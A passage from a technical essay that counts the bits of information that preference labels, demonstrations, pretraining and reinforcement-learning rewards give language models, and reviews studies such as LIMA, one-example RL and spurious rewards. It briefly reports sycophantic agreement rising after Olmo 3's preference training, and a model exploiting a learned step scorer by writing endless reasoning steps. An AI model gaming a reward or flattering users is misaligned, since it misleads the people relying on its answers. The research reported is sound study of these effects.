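| Olmo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* | 260,000 | A heuristic, GPT-4.1 | – | 260,000 | – |
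| Skywork, Liu and colleagues | 26 million | Mostly language models | – | 26 million | – |

The maximum for each dataset counts one bit per two-way choice, and the last column applies the noise formula for a single comparison. This adjustment is rough for the InstructGPT rankings because it treats each ranking as a series of independent choices. The rows marked as borrowed use the agreement rates from the InstructGPT and Anthropic data.

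The table leaves out noise-adjusted figures for machine labels because language models may share habits learned from similar training text, which would raise their agreement and inflate the figures. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed close to 80% of the time on 300 samples, while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The formula would turn these rates into 0.49 bits per label for people and 0.70 for models.

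### Demonstrations

The older recipes use fewer demonstrations than comparisons, but each demonstration carries far more information, about 600 bits for a 200-token answer if each token carries 3 bits. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts then come to about 8 million bits, at least 13 times the maximum for its rankings. Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations come to about 17 million bits, 12 times the maximum for its comparisons. *Alignment Pretraining* reports 2.1 million demonstrations for Olmo 3, or about 1.3 billion bits, nearly 5,000 times the maximum for its 260,000 labels.

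These estimates are generous. The rate of 3 bits comes from pretraining text, and the answers may be easier for a tuned model to predict, especially if another language model wrote them. Much of the content also has little to do with values. Tool use, Python algorithms, science and precise instruction-following make up at least 31% of Olmo 3's demonstrations.

Meta's experience shows that a demonstration can contain hundreds of bits and still teach a model very little. Its researchers got better results from several thousand carefully written examples than from millions of third-party examples. They later compared 180 of the human answers with the tuned model's and found that the model's were often as good, so they suggested putting more effort into comparisons. At that point, most of the bits in a new demonstration probably specified which of several good wordings the writer had chosen.

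### Pretraining: capacity, text read and information learned

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord puts GPT-4 at roughly 10¹² parameters, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits. He puts its training data at about 10¹³ tokens, which at 3 bits per token also comes to about 3 × 10¹³ bits. Ord was surprised at how well the two figures match, and he guesses that inefficiencies in learning from the text roughly cancel inefficiencies in storing it.

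Capacity depends on the storage format, so neither number measures how much the model learned. Storing each parameter in 16 bits instead of about 30 roughly halves the capacity, though the model may behave almost the same. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters, so it usually leaves capacity unchanged.

The information in a text depends on what the learner already knows, so the rate of 3 bits per token applies only to a language model that has had some training. Ord gives about 16 bits per token for a learner that knows only the list of possible tokens, and about 11 for one that also knows how common each token is. The same text therefore holds between 30 trillion and 160 trillion bits.

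The information a program learns can be much smaller than both its capacity and the information in its data. Suppose a program reads the results of a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and stores its estimate of that rate as a 32-bit number. Its capacity is 32 bits. The tosses contain about 470,000 bits, even for someone who already knows the rate. But if the program initially treated every rate as equally likely, the tosses give it only about ten bits about the coin, enough to estimate the rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Nearly all the bits it read describe the order in which heads and tails fell. A language model also reads many bits like these, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which is Ord's example of text with very little value.

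Even after a large discount for this, pretraining supplies far more bits than preference data. If GPT-4 kept only a thousandth of the 3 × 10¹³ bits, it would still have learned 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, about 20,000 times the maximum for Meta's comparisons. That is only about 24 times as many bits as Olmo 3's demonstrations supplied, but the demonstrations probably need a large discount too. With no discount on either side, Olmo 3's own 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, at 3 bits each, supplied about 14,000 times as many bits as the demonstrations and 68 million times as many as the labels.

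### How far preference data can shrink

Preference datasets also seem to contain more labels than reward models need. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets of between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, safety and reasoning, often stayed the same with more data and sometimes fell. About 10,000 examples, or 10% of a dataset, were often enough. They report that 10,000 examples from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

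More data helped on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, though by no more than about 5% per doubling on average. Meta found that the accuracy of its reward models was still rising with nearly three million comparisons. The number of labels needed therefore depends on what the test measures, and a broad benchmark may miss differences that matter to a particular developer.

Shen and colleagues also reversed a random share of the labels, and report that performance held up until 30% to 40% were reversed. If the original labels were right 84% of the time, reversing 30% of them would leave 64% right, and each label would supply 0.05 bits instead of 0.36. Yet the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy with 30% reversed, which suggests that the original datasets held several times more information than the test required.

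Their percentages overstate how robust the models are, because guessing already gets half the answers right. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, which kept 79% of its peak accuracy. If that peak was about 70%, its accuracy fell to about 55%. The reversed labels also pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50%, which can shrink the gap between two replies' scores without changing their order. Preference training uses those gaps, so accuracy understates the damage.

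In a third experiment, Shen and colleagues tried to find pairs with more information in them. They used a separate model to measure how similar the two replies in each pair were, and kept only pairs below a similarity threshold. Anthropic's dataset had many more pairs with nearly identical replies than UltraFeedback. Training on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model, but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more. Dissimilarity is a weak guide to information, since two replies can differ in almost every word and be equally good.

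Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, sorted the labels more directly. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the pairs in a different order, and for each pair averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen reply than the rejected one. For about 25% of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher despite having trained on the opposite label.

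They then ranked the pairs by this average, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Only the remaining 60% of the pairs were useful as labelled. In one near-tie, the user asked for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the rejected one asked what kind of program they were looking for.

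Wang and colleagues made the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs useful by reversing their labels. This fits the noise formula, in which a labeler who is right 16% of the time supplies as many bits as one who is right 84% of the time, provided the learner knows which labeler is which. As a check, they had GPT-4 label the validation set, and it agreed with the original labels on 16% of the 500 lowest-scoring pairs, 54% of those with averages near zero and 96% of the 500 highest-scoring. GPT-4 makes mistakes and may share some of the reward models' preferences, so this does not establish that the crowdworkers were wrong.

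A reward model can be used to compress preference labels. If it predicts a new label with accuracy a, storing that label for someone who has the model takes about h(a) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of those of other contractors, so each label still takes 0.85 or 0.89 bits to store. For Meta's helpfulness data, where the accuracy was 63%, the figure is 0.95 bits. These models therefore compress the list of choices by only about 5 to 15%, and training tries to extract that small predictable part.

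How short a description of that part could be depends on what the reader already knows. *Constitutional AI*, for example, generated its labels from a short description. Suppose it had used ten principles of 30 tokens each, at 3 bits per token. The principles would come to 900 bits, the same as the backflip, and someone with the same judge model and the same pairs could regenerate all 182,831 labels from them, apart from any randomness in the judge. The 900 bits are enough only because pretraining taught the judge what words such as "harmful" mean, and a model without that knowledge would need far more.

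### Datasets of equal size can have different effects

Many bits in a safety dataset may have nothing to do with the choice between safe and unsafe behaviour. One reply was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons. Both were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so those labels recorded something else, such as which of two unsafe replies was less bad. Meta also excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, so the safe reply always wins within the 18%. Given that one-sentence rule, the label adds no bits for anyone who knows which reply is safe.

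The information a model learns from preference labels may not be what the developer wanted. For the GPT-2 summaries, OpenAI had asked labelers only to ensure accuracy. The labelers preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, so the models learned to copy. A preference for copying takes very few bits to specify, and no one could have predicted it from the total of 60,000 labels alone.

Two sets of labels can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Models trained on a mixture of the two could learn both.

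Olmo 3 gives the closest comparison between preference sets of the same size. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version showed sycophantic agreement, or agreed too readily with users' stated beliefs. The rate more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The researchers also trained separate models on the two main parts of the preference data, each containing 125,000 comparisons. The model trained on the delta-learning pairs was more sycophantic than the one trained on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

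## What a reward signal can teach

When a model trains on checkable tasks, each episode consists of one attempt and its score. The score is a pass or a fail, so it carries at most one bit, the same maximum as a labeler's choice between two replies. But the model has to write a whole solution, which may take tens of thousands of tokens, before it receives the score.

### Bits per episode

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord uses published solution lengths to estimate how much information a reward signal supplies per token. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. Training on solutions that long supplies less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, compared with about three bits per token in most of pretraining. The rate is even lower on long tasks. METR,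 which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guesses that around a million of those were output, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens.

A pass/fail reward gives at most one bit per episode, and it gives that much only when the model passes half the time. Suppose a task has a one-token answer, and the model produces the right one with probability p. Seeing the right answer gives log₂(1/p) bits. Learning only whether the model's own attempt passed gives h(p) bits on average, where h is the binary entropy function. With p = 0.001, the right answer gives 9.97 bits and the pass/fail result gives 0.011, nearly 900 times less. With p = 0.5, both give one bit.

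On average, a pass/fail result never carries more information than the correct answer, because anyone who sees the answer can work out whether the attempt passed. When p is above one half, h(p) is larger than log₂(1/p), but only because the two quantities cover different cases. log₂(1/p) covers only the case where the model's most likely answer is right, while h(p) also averages in the rarer and more surprising case where it is wrong.

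A reward signal supplies very little information to a model that almost always fails or almost always succeeds. At a 99% pass rate, each episode gives 0.08 bits. Ord points out that this could be a problem for developers who want to push reliability above 99%.

Rewards that give partial credit could raise the limit on how much a model can learn from them. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also notes that these figures are upper limits, and raising them doesn't guarantee that a model learns more.

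### Training with almost no room to store anything

If rewards supply so little information, a model should need very little space to store what it learns from them. Developers can test this with a LoRA adapter. Training leaves the original weights fixed and, for each large weight matrix, adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The adapter's rank is the width of the thin matrices, so at rank 1 each is a single row or column of numbers.

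Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning. On large sets of demonstrations, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of training steps that depended on their rank, apparently because they ran out of capacity. On mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B for this test because Qwen, another open model family, was pretrained on data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

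Thinking Machines Lab explains the result by counting bits. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The rank-1 adapter has about three million parameters, each of which can store more than one bit. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, received at most 5.3 million bits from 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts each. That is about four times the maximum for Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, but less than the roughly 8 million bits in InstructGPT's demonstrations. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek's result.

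The count depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward. In a policy gradient method, each update is a direction, which depends only on the text the model wrote, multiplied by the advantage, which is how much better the attempt scored than expected. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so by the data-processing inequality an update can't contain more bits about the task than the advantage does. Thinking Machines Lab notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information from each episode, for instance by training a model to predict what it will observe.

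The true totals are probably much lower than these ceilings, because the 32 results on each problem all give information about the same answer. If every answer were a whole number below 1,000, all 10,000 answers would fit in about 100,000 bits, and they would be enough to reproduce every reward in the run. Answers the model already expected would take fewer bits.

A matching result at rank 1 is consistent with the bit count, but it could have another cause. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested the bit-count explanation by varying how often the reward arrives. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with one reward per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token. The per-step scores came from a model that estimates whether a step is on a correct path, and the per-token rewards measured agreement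 with a larger Qwen model. If information determined the capacity needed, the denser rewards should have needed higher ranks.

| Reward | Rank-1 accuracy | Full fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One per answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One per reasoning step (peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning with all three rewards, and Gernitis concludes that optimization, not information, limits what an adapter can do. The experiment seems too small to establish that. Each run had 100 steps of 16 attempts, so the per-answer reward supplied at most 1,600 bits, and even the per-token reward covered at most 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter may have had enough capacity for the information in every case. He also tested on only 100 problems and estimates an error of about five percentage points either way.

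### One training problem

Developers can also train on fewer problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a single problem, repeated to fill each training batch. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on 1,209 problems.

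One of the problems that worked concerns wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually gets everything right up to the last step, which is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The answer key lists 12.8. Of the untrained model's 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7 and 6.3% in 12.8, so the answer 12.8 takes about four bits to specify relative to the model's own guesses.

The model made 1,024 attempts at the same problem in each training step. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36% to a peak of 74% after 1,860 steps. By then the reward function had graded about 1.9 million attempts, all against the same four-bit answer. Choosing this problem from the pool of 1,209 adds at most about ten bits, and the text of the problem adds perhaps a few hundred.

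Much of the gain doesn't need the answer. The training objective includes an entropy term, which rewards the model for keeping its token probabilities spread out. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the sail problem with different answer keys, and once with the other terms but no reward:

| Answer key for the sail problem | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.0% |
| No reward, other training terms only | 65.4% |
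| 929725 (training never converged) | 64.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 12.7 | 73.4% |
| 12.8 | 74.8% |

About 29 of the 39 points came without any reward. Relative to that, a roughly correct answer key added nine points and the key of 4 removed eight. So a few bits in the answer key changed the model's score on hundreds of unrelated problems by as much as 18 points. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the checkpoint that did best on the test itself.

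The timing of the improvement also suggests that the reward's information wasn't the direct cause. Accuracy on the one training problem approached 100% before step 100, so a pass after that carried almost no information. Average test accuracy still rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when training on the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when training on a geometry problem.

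The model may mostly have needed a way to finish its answers. Wang and colleagues find that fixing the output format accounts for a large part of the improvement from training on some single problems and on the full set, although the sail problem gave an additional gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claimed improvements in reasoning should at least exceed the gains from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained much less. Its MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem, and to 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems.

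Gains from training on a single mathematics problem can transfer to other subjects, though probably because the training brings out something general that pretraining had already supplied. With the geometry problem alone, Wang and colleagues' model also improved from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC-Easy, a non-mathematical reasoning test, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered its score to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Ord, by contrast, expects reinforcement learning to give depth in the areas developers train on but little breadth. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing systems, which usually got worse at learning one game after training on another.

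### Random rewards

Training can improve a model's accuracy even when the reward carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so wrong answers were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping in their training algorithm, GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem. To keep training stable, clipping stops updates from pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved a set distance that way. Without clipping, random rewards should have no average effect, since the updates that raise a response's probability ought to cancel those that lower it. The researchers argue that clipping prevents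 this cancellation and can amplify behaviours that were already likely. One such behaviour, reasoning by writing out code without running it, rose from 65% of responses to more than 90%. Qwen's mathematics models tend to do better when they reason this way. The same rewards often gave no improvement on Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none exactly.

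Wu's team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards only help a model retrieve memorized answers. But long arithmetic with answers such as 8586.00036544592 is quite different from competition mathematics, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The test shows that the gain from random rewards is fragile but doesn't quite rule out Shao's explanation.

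*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, lists both explanations and a third, in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and random rewards help any sufficiently strong model, including some outside the Qwen family. The review describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Under all three explanations, the improvement comes from pretraining, because random rewards contain no information about the answers.

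Prompts supply some information even when rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on inputs made of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Two starting models also changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses with identical random rewards.

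### Can reinforcement learning exceed the base model?

These results all concern gains a model could make without learning anything new. It is harder to determine whether correct rewards, in the quantities developers use, can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The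 trained models seem to have become more reliable on problems that were already solvable, and to have lost the ability to solve some that the starting models solved occasionally.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the starting model had solved 25 of these, 24 with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 with at least one valid chain. By contrast, training on the output of a stronger model expanded the range of problems a model could solve. This is consistent with the bit counts, since the stronger model's text contains information missing from the smaller model and its own attempts.

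Gernitis's small model shows the same effect. Before training, its best guess was right 37.5% of the time, and at least one of four sampled attempts was right 53.5% of the time. Training with pass/fail rewards raised the accuracy of its best guess to about 52%.

Wu's team report the opposite on their clean arithmetic problems, where they say correct rewards took Qwen past the starting model's ceiling. But they estimate that ceiling with pass@16, while Yue's results depend on values of k up to 1,024, so the two findings are compatible.

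Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so pass@k is only meaningful for realistic values of k. This caveat matters more for longer tasks. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the starting model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 99%, the model solves the problem 90% of the time, and Yue's test would correctly show that the starting model could already reach the solution. If the task has 100 such steps, the trained model succeeds 37% of the time, but the starting model would need about 10³⁰ attempts. The test would then suggest that training had added a new ability, even though the starting model could already get each step right half the time.

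Selecting that one 100-step solution by its outcome alone would take 100 bits. It would take far fewer if a single habit, such as checking each line of working, improved every step and the model already showed that habit in some of its attempts. So whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities depends partly on whether "new" refers to individual steps or to whole solutions. Yue et al.'s results cover tasks of the length that open models were training on in early 2025, and they suggest that larger runs and many-step interaction with an environment might not follow the same pattern.

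### A few bits aimed at the right target

The low bit rate is hard to reconcile with how quickly reinforcement learning works. Wang and colleagues found one problem that raised their model's MATH500 score by 28 points within 20 steps of training on it. Twenty steps of pretraining produce no comparable gain, even though pretraining supplies thousands of times more bits per token.

One answer is that next-token training and reinforcement learning provide information about different things. Suppose a 1,000-token solution carries three bits per token, and only about five of its 3,000 bits concern the choice of method that decides whether the answer is right. The rest specify wording and layout. Next-token training gives the five useful bits no special weight, so their effect can get lost among the others. A pass/fail result supplies at most one bit, but that bit is about success. Since a pretrained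 model can already attempt the task, a few such bits may be enough to move it a short way in the right direction. The same argument implies that reinforcement learning will fail when the required behaviour is far from anything the model does, as in learning a language from scratch.

Gernitis's comparison gives some support to this. The per-token reward from a larger model was much denser than the pass/fail reward, but after 100 steps of training with each, it had raised accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 14.5 for pass/fail. The per-token reward was for resembling the larger model, and right answers were only a by-product. Gernitis gives this as the reason for the smaller gain, and suggests training to convergence to find how far the per-token reward can raise accuracy.

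Another common piece of evidence is weaker. People report that next-token training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients, even though every token in those attempts contributes to the loss. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no outside information about the task except that the attempts passed. Both methods get about the same amount of outside information, so the difference in results must come from how they use it, for example because policy gradients also learn from failures.

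A reward can also teach the wrong behavior. In Gernitis's runs with rewards for each reasoning step, accuracy rose for 20 to 40 training steps and then fell to zero by about training step 80 in every configuration. The model had started writing more and more reasoning steps, each of which could earn a reward, until it hit the length limit without giving an answer.

### Information a learner can use

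Counting Shannon bits also assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. The answer to the sail problem would give such a learner no information, because the text of the problem already determines it. The same is true of every mathematics problem with a unique answer. So if Shannon information were the right measure of what rewards teach about mathematics, the total would be zero for every run in this section, including those with correct rewards.

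Real learners have limited computing power, so what matters to them is usable information, the information they can extract with that power. Processing can't increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing for someone who has the key and unlimited time, but it greatly helps someone who wants to read the message now. Similarly, when a model samples 1,000 solutions and a program identifies the three that work, the computation turns what the problem implies into examples that training can reinforce.

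Ord cites DeepMind's Go-playing agents as a case where reinforcement learning produced strongly superhuman play. The rules of Go take up about a page, and each game returns a win or a loss. The agents' skill came from the rules and the computation together, so the information in the rules alone would have been a very poor guide to how good the agents could become. The one-bit ceiling limits what a developer communicates through each reward, but not what a model can work out from the task with enough attempts.

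Value information is different because a labeler's preference between two replies to a nervous speaker doesn't follow from the text the way the cube root of 2,048 follows from arithmetic. A model can use computation to make better use of what it learned about people in pretraining, but where that doesn't settle the question, the answer has to come from someone outside the model.

### From checkable tasks to preferences

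In preference training, a reward model scores each reply, which makes two of the limits above less relevant. The score can take many values instead of only pass or fail, and the reward model can score any reply the tuned model writes. If 256 levels of score were distinguishable, each scored reply could give the tuned model up to eight bits, and a million replies could give it up to eight million.

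More scoring by a reward model can teach a language model more about the reward model without teaching it more about people. The scores can carry no more information from people than the labels contained, and the rest would reflect the reward model's pretraining and mistakes. For example, Gernitis's per-step scorer was a learned judge with no access to the correct answers, and the model learned the scorer's weakness within 100 steps.

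A model won't necessarily find such a weakness. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers an error can't exploit it, and Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting errors in training where Qwen models of similar size didn't. The prior affects which errors in a reward matter, as well as which abilities the reward can bring out.

The drift penalty shows how the prior enters. The objective from the first section, average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution:

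P_tuned(reply) ∝ P_start(reply) × e^(score/β)

Each reply's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. In the earlier example, the behaviour had a starting probability of 1 in 1,024. Suppose every other reply has the same lower score. With β = 0.5, a lead of two points multiplies the odds by about 55, so the behaviour appears in about 5% of replies. A lead of 4.6 points raises that to about 90%. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution explains why scores mainly reweight replies the starting model could already produce.

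The random-reward results suggest that training can strengthen a model's existing habits without any information from the reward, so a change after preference training need not come from the labels. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for general readers recommends random rewards as a routine control, and the same idea would work for preferences. A developer could shuffle the labels, fit a reward model to them, and tune a second copy of the language model against it. A change that appears in both copies, such as more agreement with users, would have come from the starting model and the training procedure. Only the difference between the copies would be evidence of what the labelers wanted.

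## Experiments that tune a model on very few examples

Another way to test the claim about selection is to fine-tune a base model on very few, but good, examples. If the model can already behave like an assistant, a small set should be enough to bring the behaviour out.

### A thousand written examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used supervised learning to fine-tune Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses. They selected 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

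A dataset of a thousand examples can still contain many bits. The responses contain about 685,000 tokens, more than half of them in the wikiHow articles. At 3 bits per token, that is about two million bits, more than the maximum of 1.4 million for the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

Zhou and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare replies from the tuned model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers judged LIMA's reply better or equally good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. These figures include ties, so LIMA won outright less often. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, with broadly similar results.

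This led Zhou and colleagues to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They add the corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

The corollary could be true even if the hypothesis is false. Two million bits of text can hold new knowledge as well as style, and graders can rate a model highly on everyday prompts even if it lacks abilities that those prompts don't require.

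In one follow-up experiment, the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve the grade, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point. In another, they added 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples, and the share of excellent replies in ten test chats rose from 45% to 76%. The model could already hold a conversation some of the time, so the 30 examples probably made an existing behaviour more reliable.

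### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the model's weights unchanged and put the same prompt before every query. The prompt contains a general instruction to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three sample queries with answers. In one sample, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole their money, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, so at 3 bits per token it carries about 3,000 bits, roughly 1/700 as many as LIMA's responses.

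They tested base models on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the replies to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the replies to 200 harmful or provocative ones for safety. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model, three-example prompt | Version tuned by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
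| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the prompt explains much of this. With plainer sample answers and no general instruction, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Lin and colleagues wrote their sample answers as friendly introductions followed by numbered lists, because ChatGPT and similar models often answer that way. That may have favoured the prompted models, since OpenAI's models also did the scoring. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgements on 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, so bias in the GPT judges doesn't fully explain the scores, though people may like the same style.

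The same team also looked at which words tuning changes. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer a query, then checked how the base model would have ranked each token of that answer, given all the tokens before it. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Words that carry facts mostly matched. The mismatches were mainly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Remember", and refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Mismatches were more common near the start of an answer.

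This is good evidence that the facts in an answer come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that tuning changes little of importance. In a 200-token reply, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a single "sorry" near the start can decide whether the model helps with a harmful request. The method also has the base model predict each token from the chat model's preceding words. After "I'm sorry, but I", a base model will probably rank "cannot" highly, even if it would never have started the sentence that way.

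### Responses without instructions, and training on one task

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the examples need to include the prompt as well as the answer. They tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on only the responses from an extended LIMA dataset. A language model then compared each tuned model's replies with those of the same base model tuned on complete instruction-response pairs. Two equally good models would each win half the time.

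They also tuned the base models on complete pairs from a single narrow task and tried three hand-written rules with no training. The figures below are win rates against the model tuned on complete pairs.

| What the researchers did to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuned on responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Tuned on school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
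| Tuned on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Applied three rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

Responses without instructions don't teach a model which answer goes with which question, so the base models must have had that information already. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by giving a model an instruction and two good responses, one written for that instruction and one for a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave the matching response a higher probability 80.4% of the time. Tuning on instruction-response pairs didn't improve this rate, which was 77.4% afterward. The base model seems to lack only the tendency to answer the question instead of continuing the text differently.

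The single-task results bear on whether the base model's possible behaviours are linked across prompts. A set of 571 poems does not show how to write a biography, yet the model tuned on poems wrote one in ordinary prose when asked. We would expect this if tuning on a few prompts selects a general manner, such as that of someone who answers requests, that then applies to every prompt. An exception was the model tuned on chess games, which replied to almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because nearly all games open with one of a few moves.

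The three rules raise the probability of ending the reply as it gets longer, penalise repeated tokens, and adjust the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. Naming 15 tokens takes about 240 bits at 16 bits each, the figure Ord gives for a learner that knows only the list of tokens. The complete rules could therefore fit in several hundred bits. They make a base model respond to requests, but not well. The model lost about three-quarters of its comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three sample replies they print is a really good answer.

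### What more examples add

LIMA used graders to judge open-ended replies, whereas Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used standard tests of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 or as many as the dataset held. Scores kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task. On such a curve, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so a small set of examples is never enough to reach a plateau.

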